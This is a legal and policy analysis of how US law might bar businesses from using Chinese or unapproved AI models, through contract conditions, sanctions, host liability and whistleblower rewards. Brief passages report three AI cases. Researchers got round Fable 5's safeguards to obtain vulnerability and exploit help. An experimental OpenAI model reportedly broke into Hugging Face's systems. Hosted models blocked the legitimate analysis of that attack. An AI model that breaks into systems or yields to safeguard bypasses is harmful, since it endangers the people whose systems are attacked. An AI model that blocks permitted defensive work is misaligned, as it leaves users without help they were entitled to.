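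The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a much longer list for fiscal 2027. Section 1651 of its bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), adds ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu. It also adds derivative models, which are models made from a listed one by further training, compression, merging or training on its outputs. The drafting is careless in places. For example, one entry lists MiniMax as "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax" (Mistral is a French developer).

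The 2026 act only required the Secretary to consider guidance against risky AI from a wider class of companies, which includes any AI company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Section 1651 of the bill would require the guidance, and contractors would have 90 days after it came out to stop using the AI it covered. Models from the ten named companies would instead fall under the existing DeepSeek ban. The ban's 30-day deadline ran from the 2026 act and has long passed, so contractors would apparently get no time to replace these models, even though replacing an embedded model might take months.

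Contractors could also break this rule without dealing with any Chinese company. A programmer who used Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on a Moonshot model, to write software for the Pentagon would put their employer in breach. SpaceX, a large military contractor, has since bought Anysphere.

To make such ancestry visible, Section 1652 of the same bill would bar the Pentagon from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor had submitted a machine-readable "bill of materials" giving each model's name, version, supplier, origin and lineage. The contractor would have to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request. The list would include models that a company runs on its own machines, which are the hardest for outsiders to find. A different section, on the use of government data, requires AI suppliers to certify that they comply and provides for fines and contract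 termination if they do not. Section 1651 has no such clause, although a false bill of materials could expose a contractor to liability under general fraud law.

None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The committee reported its bill on 15 June, and Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and they still had only the committee's version to use for the Senate.

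Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced a civilian counterpart, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), on 1 October. Zhou explains that it would forbid every federal agency to use or buy models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules. The bill would directly bind agencies, but an American software company that built a product on Qwen would lose its federal customers, though it could still sell the product to everyone else. Zhou expects the bill to discourage companies that serve the government from using such models even in products for other customers, since many would rather keep one version of a product than two.

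### The Huawei and ZTE precedent

Congress has previously imposed a broader duty on contractors than any of these. *AI supply chain and security*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, calls Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act the most notable earlier use of such bans. The section covers telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and radios and cameras from three other Chinese companies when customers use them for security purposes.

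Section 889 took effect in two parts. From August 2019, agencies could not buy products or services that contained the equipment as a substantial or essential component. From August 2020, they also could not sign a contract with any company that used the equipment, even in a part of its business with no federal work. A hotel chain that wanted to house government staff could lose the contract because of a Huawei switch in its own head office. The second part is much wider than Section 1532, which covers only work on Pentagon contracts. But it binds only the company that signs with the government, so it does not cover equipment that subcontractors use in their own offices.

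Before winning a contract, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses banned equipment, then state whether it does. The procurement rules define this as an inquiry "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made the equipment, and they do not require an audit. The company might search its purchase records and ask its network staff. If it reports that it uses banned equipment, it must describe the equipment, and the agency normally cannot sign the contract without a waiver. A company that finds banned equipment during the contract has one business day to report it and ten more to explain what it is doing about it.

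The company's answer is a certification, a signed statement that exposes it to penalties if false. Under the False Claims Act, the Justice Department or a private whistleblower can sue a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. So a company that signed without looking would be in more danger than one that searched its records sensibly and missed one camera. The company that searched could lose its contract but would have a good defence to a fraud suit.

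The agencies that wrote the rule for the second part estimated that it would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. Much of this cost came from checking for Huawei equipment, which companies had to do even if they had none. In August 2020 the Pentagon obtained a temporary waiver for low-risk purchases because many of its suppliers were not ready to comply.

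Publicly reported penalties for false Section 889 statements are rare. In 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing catalogue, reported that contractors were still offering prohibited items through it. He found that the agency relied too much on contractors' own statements and had done too little about those who broke the rule repeatedly. Penalties may be rare because most companies removed the equipment, or because few officials looked for it. The inspector general's findings suggest that poor checking is at least part of the explanation.

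A model ban with the same standard of inquiry would probably work well against openly documented use. DoorDash could hardly claim to have found nothing, because it had evaluation files and spending records. But the standard covers only "information in the entity's possession", which would not include a supplier's secret. A contractor that used Composer 2 before outsiders identified its base could truthfully have denied using a banned model, and would then have had one business day to report the problem after learning of it. Section 889 had a milder version of this problem, because other companies sell Hikvision and Dahua cameras under their own brand names. An inspector can open a camera and look at the parts, but identifying a renamed model file may need technical tests.

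In 2026, contractors faced a related duty over an American model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any commercial business with it. That would have gone further than Section 889, which bans equipment but lets contractors do other business with its maker. The formal designation in March was narrower. Anthropic said it applied only to the use of Claude directly on Pentagon contracts, which would make it close to Section 1532. A federal judge in California blocked it later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Officials had tried to impose this duty without a new law from Congress,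 and the judge's reasons for stopping them also bear on the limits of contract conditions.

Even the broadest contract condition would not cover most businesses. Roughly 100,000 companies win federal contracts each year, fewer than 2 per cent of firms with employees. These include many of the largest companies, so the condition would cover a larger share of AI use than of firms. A local accountant or a start-up with no government customers would have no duty under it.

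### Trade law

Trade law could reach those companies, but the measure politicians mention most often, the Commerce Department's Entity List, would not. The list restricts what people may send to a listed company. An American exporter needs a licence to supply it with controlled goods, software or technology. Americans may still buy the company's products and download what it publishes. If the department listed Moonshot, DoorDash could keep running Moonshot's Kimi models on American servers. Moonshot would have more trouble getting American chips, and some customers might leave to be safe, but no customer would break the law just by using its models.

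Sanctions go further, because under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block a company's property and forbid Americans to deal in it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese developers found to have stolen American technology by training on the outputs of American models. A draft House bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify such companies and consider both sanctioning them and adding them to the Commerce blacklist, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

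If Treasury sanctioned Alibaba in this way, an American company that paid it for a hosted model would clearly violate the sanctions. A company that had downloaded free Qwen weights a year earlier is a harder case, because it pays Alibaba nothing and need never contact it again. But Alibaba still owns whatever copyright exists in the model and sets the licence terms, so the government could argue that anyone who relies on the licence is dealing in Alibaba's property. Treasury would need to settle this in its rules, since companies cannot be expected to guess. Treasury can impose civil fines for sanctions violations without proving intent, while prosecutors need to prove wilfulness.

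The most suitable existing power comes from a less well-known 2019 executive order, which rests on the same emergency law. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from a "foreign adversary" when they pose an undue risk. Under the order, these transactions include installing and using the technology as well as buying it, so Commerce could write a rule that applies directly to deployers.

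In practice, the department has targeted sellers. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already there, but told people and businesses that they would face no penalty for continuing to use the software. Antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates, so there was little need to pursue users. In January 2025 the department restricted Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars. Carmakers and importers, not drivers, have to comply and file declarations.

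Neither approach can easily be applied to open weights. A downloaded model works just as well after a ban, even if its developer never updates it, and there may be no American seller to restrict. Commerce would have to act against the companies that run the model or the services that host and distribute it. A rule against use alone, applied to ordinary businesses across the country, would go far beyond what Commerce has done with this power.

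All of these powers also require a foreign connection. They could cover DeepSeek, but a president could not plausibly use them to stop American companies from using an American open-weight model just because it lacked government approval.

### An approval requirement

Only a general approval law would cover both foreign and American models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals for regulating advanced models that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

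Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval system that prinz's ban on non-approved models assumes. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal standards.

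According to Hashim and colleagues, the duties in all three fall on developers. Even the SAFE AI Act's liability rules, which they call ambitious, would make the developer pay when its model takes unintended actions against outsiders. They mention no duty on an ordinary business to check that its model has approval. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July on an earlier House bill that would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

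These proposals could control an American developer that wants to sell hosted access. They would do much less about a developer in Hangzhou that never applies for a licence and publishes its weights on a server outside the United States. An American company could legally download and use that model unless the law also prohibited the use of unapproved models. The law might even make the unapproved model more attractive, because its developer would avoid the cost and delay of approval that its American rivals would face.

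Congress has already imposed this kind of duty for chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act makes it unlawful to use a chemical "for commercial purposes" if the user knew or had reason to know that someone had made or distributed it in violation of certain rules, including those on government review of new chemicals. Lawmakers could similarly forbid a business to use an AI model commercially if it knew or had reason to know that the model lacked approval. Households would be exempt, as they were from the BSA's campaign. A business would be liable if it ignored a public register of approved models, but would have a defence if its supplier had lied convincingly.

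Whether to include that defence is a real choice, because strict liability is easier to enforce but catches more innocent companies. Suppose that investigators would find and punish 10 per cent of deliberate violators under strict liability, and also 4 per cent of careful companies, because a supplier had hidden a restricted model in a product. In Becker's model, $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.04$. For a company that would save $2 million by breaking the rule, the penalty must satisfy

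$$(0.10 - 0.04)F > \$2\text{ million},$$

which comes to about $33 million. Now suppose that the government must prove that the company knew or should have known, and that it manages this in only half of the deliberate cases but never against a careful company. Then $p = 0.05$, $q = 0$, and the penalty has to exceed $40 million. With these invented figures, a rule that halves the number of successful cases needs a penalty only a fifth larger. Strict liability would have a clearer advantage if careful companies could protect themselves by questioning their suppliers, because $q$ would then fall and buyers would start to demand honest answers. The case for it is therefore stronger where something like the Pentagon's bill of materials already exists.

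### Limits on the government's power

A ban under emergency powers would face an objection based on the emergency law itself. Congress amended the law in 1988 and 1994 so that presidents cannot use it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials, whatever their format. The examples in the statute include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The judges rejected the government's argument that it was only regulating business dealings, because they found that the restrictions would indirectly stop people from exchanging videos and other protected material.

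A company that wanted to keep using Qwen could argue that published weights are information too, since they are a file of numbers that anyone may copy. The government would answer that the statute's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, while a company runs a model to do work, like any other software. It could add that a rule against business use leaves everyone free to import the file and study it. That second argument is weaker than it looks, because the exemption also covers indirect regulation, and most companies have no reason to import a model they are forbidden to use. The TikTok rulings do not settle the question, because they concerned the content that users shared rather than the program that carried it.

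Congress could avoid the dispute by passing a new statute, because the exemption limits only the president's emergency powers. It did so with TikTok in 2024, when it required the Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services.

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Model weights are harder to defend as expression than source code, which programmers can read, because weights are billions of numbers that people can barely interpret.

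Even if courts treat weights as speech, the people who publish or study them would have the strongest free-speech claim. Airbnb is not expressing an idea when it uses a model to summarise its support calls. It could invoke the public's right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 in a case about Communist mail, but a ban limited to commercial use would still let its staff read the weights and publish research on them. A ban on hosting or distributing weights would be easier to challenge on these grounds than a ban on using them in business.

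The government's reason for the ban could matter as much as the wording of the ban. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, mainly because the app could give China personal data on some 170 million Americans. A Chinese model on an American company's own server need not send anything to China, so that reason would not apply. Officials could point instead to hidden flaws in a model or to dependence on Chinese suppliers, neither of which concerns the ideas the model expresses. If they banned a model because its answers repeated Chinese propaganda, courts would probably treat the ban as a restriction on viewpoint and apply a much stricter test. The Senate defence bill would make the Pentagon's AI suppliers label output that draws on foreign propaganda, but states that it does not restrict the sources a model may use.

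Contract conditions are the legally safest option. When Huawei challenged Section 889, a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2020 that Congress was deciding how to spend public money, not punishing the company without trial. But the First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against critics even when it is the customer, and in the Anthropic case the California judge found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticising its position.

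Some critics would object to a general ban even if it were lawful. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council in July 2026, accepted that the government may decline to buy Chinese models but argued that regulators should otherwise police "conduct, not code". He asked how a ban would treat an American company that ran a Chinese model on local servers, or a Chinese model improved by an American start-up and later hosted in Europe. He also cited a letter in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies reported that nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products.

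A duty on deployers answers part of this objection, because it would regulate the conduct of running a model for profit and leave the code itself free to circulate. It would clearly apply to the company with local servers. His other example is harder, since a customer in Ohio might use the improved model through a European service without knowing where the model came from. The cost to start-ups would also remain, whether lawmakers called the rule a ban on code or on conduct.

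His best example is Hugging Face's response to a break-in. According to preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the company's systems, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because hosted models had blocked the work. A strict ban on business use would have prohibited that analysis. Case-by-case waivers like those in Section 1532 would not have helped, because a company cannot wait for an official to answer during a break-in. The security research exception in H.R. 10670 is a better approach, provided that it covers emergency work as well as planned studies.

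## The legal duty on hosts, repositories and model providers

A duty on deployers applies to millions of businesses, but many of them get their models from a handful of companies, and a government could place a duty on those companies instead. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called this gatekeeper liability. It falls on private parties who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries, but who can disrupt the wrong by refusing to cooperate. An accountant, for example, can stop some frauds by refusing to sign false accounts, because investors will not buy shares without the signature.

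Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman thought such a duty should meet:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a government can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop the misconduct.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers.
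- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Hidden use of a dangerous model plausibly meets the condition about penalties, because enforcers rarely detect it. Cloud companies earn money from customers who run such models, so they have little reason to turn those customers away. But companies differ greatly in how reliably they can stop such use and how cheaply they can detect it.

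A gatekeeper is often easier to deter than the wrongdoer. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, points out that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct. In Becker's terms, their $g$ is small. Suppose a company would save $2 million by running a restricted model and has a one in fifty chance of being punished. Only a penalty above $100 million would deter it. If the company runs the model on rented servers, and the cloud company makes a profit of $60,000 from the account, a penalty of just over $3 million at the same odds would persuade the cloud company to refuse the business.

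The same arithmetic makes gatekeepers too cautious. If the penalty were $10 million, the cloud company would do better to refuse any $60,000 customer with more than a 0.6 per cent chance of triggering it. It would then turn away many customers who had done nothing wrong. Kraakman treated such harm to innocent people as a reason against the duty, and Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued that strict liability would make online gatekeepers block too much.

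*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to the liability of individuals and businesses deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is hard to show. By that test, a government that already penalises deployers should ask how much more use of restricted models it would prevent by also penalising hosts, and what the monitoring would cost.

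### Who can withhold a model

Four kinds of company could act as gatekeepers for AI models.

| Company | What it can withhold | What it normally sees | How a customer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | All access to the model | Every account and request | Use a false identity, or a different model |
| Reseller of model access | Access through its own service | Its accounts, and the model each one uses | Find another reseller, or download the weights if they are public |
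| Cloud company that rents out machines | Computing power | Who rents which machines, and for how long | Buy machines, or rent them abroad |
| Model repository | The file | Uploads to its site and downloads from it | Copy the file from another user or a foreign site |

The developer of a hosted model meets Kraakman's conditions best, because a customer who loses access cannot get the same model elsewhere without the developer's cooperation. Resellers also know which models they are selling. Airbnb, for example, gets its Chinese models through American providers, which could stop offering them without inspecting anything. But a customer with some technical skill could run an open-weight model without a reseller.

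Cloud companies often rent out machines as well as selling access to models. To learn which model a customer runs on a rented machine, the company would have to look inside it. That would be expensive, and many customers would object because they use rented machines to process medical records, legal files and trade secrets. It would be cheaper to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities and ask large customers to certify that they run no restricted model. A dishonest customer could lie, but investigators could later find the signed false statement.

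Repositories host the model file and can remove it once they know it is forbidden. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) used incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai to study how these sites moderate the models users upload. They consider this one of the hardest problems platforms have faced, because an AI system can both contain illegal content and serve as an open-ended tool. The sites have responded with licences, restricted access and automated moderation, which Gorwa and Veale regard as important but limited. An official list of restricted models would spare repositories the hardest judgement, whether a model is dangerous, but they would still have to recognise a restricted model that someone had retrained and uploaded under another name.

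Kraakman also distinguished several gatekeeper roles, including the "bouncer", who turns people away on a simple test, and the "chaperone", who has a long relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A repository can act as a bouncer by refusing any file on the list. The developer of a hosted model can act as a chaperone because it sees the requests. A law that expected a cloud company to chaperone every rented machine would require far more surveillance than most carry out now.

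The wording of the duty also affects whether gatekeepers look for violations. Zittrain describes two early defamation cases against American online services. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe was not liable for a newsletter in its library because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, with much heavier responsibility, because it screened its message boards. Prodigy would have been safer if it had screened less, and Congress changed the law the following year. A law on AI models could also discourage hosts from looking for violations if it made them liable only for those they had discovered.

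A notice rule, like the one Europe adopted for illegal online content, could avoid this problem. The government would send the repository the names and fingerprints of restricted files, and the repository would have to remove them by a deadline. Honest repositories could easily comply, but altered copies would remain available until somebody reported them.

### The hosting order that the White House dropped

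The abandoned executive order on hosting Chinese models, which Axios described in July 2026, would have relied on a security guarantee and liability for breaches instead of a list. Officials would not have had to prove that a particular model was dangerous, because each host would have judged the danger itself and been liable if its judgment was wrong.

No host can truthfully guarantee that a computer system will never be breached. A company that signed such a guarantee would in effect have been insuring its customers, and would have had to charge more for Chinese models or stop offering them. The order might therefore have worked as a ban even on Chinese models that were no more vulnerable than American ones, which would not have carried the same liability.

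The order would also have needed to say whether the host was liable only for breaches that the model caused. Attackers often get in through a stolen password or an unpatched server, which has nothing to do with the model. If the host paid only when the model caused the breach, investigators would have to prove the cause, which might be impossible months later. If the host paid whatever the cause, the rule would be simple to enforce but would punish the choice of a Chinese model even when the model had not caused the harm. A company that ran Qwen on its own servers might not have counted as a host.

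The officials who blocked the order because they wanted to protect innovation also blocked draft Commerce rules against Chinese open models and a proposed security advisory. These decisions depended partly on who held office. By July 2026 the influential White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had left, and the success of Moonshot's latest Kimi model had revived talk of a ban. Commercial interests were involved too. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

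### An order to a single developer

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models shows how fast a government can act when one company controls access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models.

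The order covered only foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, expected in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* that the order rested partly on export rules that restrict foreign nationals' access to technology even inside the United States. He advised companies to find out which staff could lawfully keep using a model under such an order. With more time, Anthropic might have been able to separate its customers in the same way.

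Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards and getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that much weaker models could do the same. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that matched Fable 5 in the company's tests. If that is right, the order removed one source of an ability that people could still get from a Chinese model.

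Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to some future models.

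This was an easy case for enforcement. Anthropic is an American company with a public reputation, had nothing to gain by hiding, and could switch off the models itself. The resellers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, depended on Anthropic for access to them. An order to Moonshot would have had none of these advantages.

### A ban on sellers that spared users

The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software took much longer, nearly three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) traces the case from a Justice Department referral in August 2021, through a subpoena in May 2022 and an initial decision in October 2023, to the final order in June 2024. Kaspersky had far more opportunity to defend itself than Anthropic had. It had a chance to respond and proposed ways to reduce the risk, but the department rejected these proposals.

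The order gave Kaspersky and its customers time to adjust. The company could not make new agreements with Americans from 20 July, and had to stop providing updates from 29 September. From that later date, other businesses could not resell the software or build it into their own products. The department was particularly worried about products that contained Kaspersky's code but were sold under another brand, because buyers might not know what they were installing. Violators faced civil penalties, or criminal ones if they acted wilfully. THE Journal's *Feds Ban Kaspersky Sales, Citing 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024) notes that the ban also covered American customers abroad, including the foreign branches of American companies.

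Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) urged existing users to switch quickly. The ban did not penalise those who kept using the software, but the notice warned that they would bear the security risk themselves. That September, Kaspersky used its update system to replace its program on many American computers with another company's product, UltraAV. Moonshot has no such system for replacing copies of Kimi that people have downloaded.

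The reasons for the ban also apply better to Kaspersky than to an open-weight model. The department found that Kaspersky's staff could use the program's deep access to customers' computers to collect data or withhold protection, and that the Russian government could compel them to help. A model developer has no continuing access to weights that run on someone else's server. Officials could still argue that the developer hid a flaw in the model before publishing it, but they would need different evidence.

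### A law that nobody enforced

Congress placed the legal duty in the 2024 TikTok law on the businesses that distribute and host the app. The House version, *H.R. 7521* (2024), made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the app through an app store or internet hosting service in the United States while a Chinese company controlled it. It ruled out enforcement against individual users. Its definition of hosting included file hosting, cloud hosting and virtual private servers, so a similar law about models could cover both Hugging Face and Amazon. But the prohibition applied only to services carried out within US borders, so a similar law would not reach a repository in China.

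According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the enacted law let the Attorney General seek penalties of up to $5,000 for every American who accessed, maintained or updated TikTok because of a company's violation. For about 170 million users, the maximum penalty would be about $850 billion. No app store that believed the government would enforce the law could earn enough from one app to justify that risk.

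The prohibition took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it, and TikTok went offline for hours. Donald Trump took office on 20 January and delayed enforcement. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok* says that the service came back on 19 January, but the app did not return to Apple's and Google's stores until 13 February, reportedly because the companies still feared liability. The two stores obeyed the law for those 25 days even though the president had said he would not enforce it. People who already had the app could still use it during that time, because removing an app from a store prevents new downloads and updates but does not delete installed copies.

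The stores relented after the Justice Department gave them written assurances. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement*, reports that the letters treated the companies as having committed no violation, based on the president's directives. In a further letter to Google, Attorney General Bondi (2025) repeated the president's view that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties. 9to5Mac lists ten companies that received such letters in April, after Trump had extended the deadline again, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The delays continued until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American app in January 2026.

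In Becker's terms, Congress had set a huge $F$ and the president then reduced $p$ almost to zero. A duty on a few large companies is easy to enforce but just as easy to suspend, since officials need to write only ten letters. Millions of voters used TikTok, which also gave the president a political reason to suspend the duty. Few voters would notice if Qwen disappeared from an American cloud service, although the start-ups that depend on it would complain.

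### Whether a ban can reach published weights

Tony Peng objects to a ban on open models because people share published weights "globally in minutes". MacCarthy replied in August 2026 by comparing the ban to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments keep even though some people break them. To enforce the ban, MacCarthy would rely on the platforms and clouds that US law can reach.

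Peng is right about copying. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent, which lets users copy a file from one another without a central site. Meta asked repositories to take copies down, but the model remained easy to find. Zittrain describes a similar result in music. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, but the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. Copyright is the closest of MacCarthy's comparisons, and it is not encouraging. Guns are a poor comparison because police can remove a gun by seizing it, but many copies of a model remain after a repository deletes one.

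MacCarthy's case is stronger for running the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. It is easy to copy, taking a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit a second. But a business that wants quick answers from it needs a server with about a terabyte of fast memory, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many businesses would rather rent one from a cloud company. Smaller models run on an ordinary office computer, so a duty on cloud companies would do little to restrict their use.

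Zittrain predicted that when regulators ran out of intermediaries, they would turn to the people who write software. Regulators could, for example, require the developers of programs that run models on local machines to block every model on an official list. But several popular programs are open source, so a competent user could delete the check. The rule would mostly stop people who did not know they were running a restricted model. That would still be useful for enforcing a commercial ban, but not for stopping a determined attacker.

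MacCarthy concedes that foreign hosts are a gap. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, likewise warned in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report, that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more leverage to win China's cooperation if every model, open or closed, had to meet U.S. safety rules before entering the American market. But that leverage depends on how much Chinese developers earn in the American market, and companies like Airbnb and DoorDash had paid them nothing for their models.

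A duty on deployers covers part of this gap. An American company that rents a server in Singapore to run a restricted model avoids every American gatekeeper, but a ban on use would still apply to it because it is American. The foreign host would have no duty to tell American officials, so they would probably learn of the violation only from someone inside the company.

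## Whistleblowers and rewards

When a company runs a restricted model on its own machines or on a foreign server, its staff may be the only people who can tell the government. An employee who reports the company could collect a reward and might feel that they had done the right thing, but they could also lose their job and struggle to find another. Most rewards depend on whether investigators believe the report and can win a case with it. Let $W$ be the reward, $b$ the chance that a report earns it, $M$ the money value the employee puts on following their conscience, and $C$ the cost they expect from retaliation. An employee who weighs these things up will report when

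$$bW + M > C.$$

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, uses a similar condition, without the conscience term, to study qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. His data suggest rough values for $b$ and $W$. Of 3,269 completed health care suits, only 35.7 per cent recovered any money, and the whistleblower's median payment was $250,000. A 35.7 per cent chance of $250,000 is worth about $89,000, before the lawyer's share. An engineer on $200,000 a year who expected to be out of work for six months would expect to lose more than that, about $100,000 in pay. The average payment was much higher, about $1.3 million per suit filed, because a few whistleblowers received very large sums. The median suit took 2.6 years.

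Retaliation seems to be common. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of the employees who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Employees who expected even worse treatment may have kept quiet, and these figures would not include them.

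Many whistleblowers say they acted more out of conscience than for money. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people who had brought successful cases. None named money as the main motive, and 18 of the 22 who had worked inside the companies first tried to fix the problem internally. Bankhead (2010) reports that many felt the money did not match their sacrifices. People who have won large sums have a reason to play down the money, but about half of the BSA's informants wanted no reward.

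Illegal use of a restricted model might trouble an employee's conscience less than medical fraud does. Someone who knows that a hospital is billing for unnecessary operations can picture the patients. An engineer whose employer summarises support calls with a Chinese model may see no victim, and may think the ban only protects American AI companies from competition. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, legal scholars who surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct, concluded in 2010 that payment may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when the misconduct already offends people's ethics. If they are right, rewards would matter most when staff care little about a commercial restriction, and least when a colleague is using a model to plan an attack.

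### How governments pay informants

Officials can keep the power to decide whether to pay a reward. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division started a programme like this with the Postal Service in July 2025 and paid its first reward, $1 million, in January 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the informant had reported rigged bidding on a used-car auction site. EBLOCK, which had bought the site and did not immediately stop the scheme, agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine. The informant received about 30 per cent of the fine, the top of the programme's range.

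According to DLA Piper's *DOJ's first whistleblower payout signals a new era of antitrust enforcement* (2026), a reward requires new information, a fine or recovery of at least $1 million, and a violation that harmed the Postal Service in some way. In this case, the harm was that the conspirators had mailed documents. An informant who meets every condition may still receive nothing, as under the BSA's terms, so an employee cannot easily estimate $b$ before reporting. DLA Piper quotes a senior official who described "a frenzy of people coming forward", but this is an official's impression of the department's own programme, and a single payment is little evidence of how well the programme works.

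The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must by law pay eligible whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. One successful whistleblower received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any from the wrongdoer.

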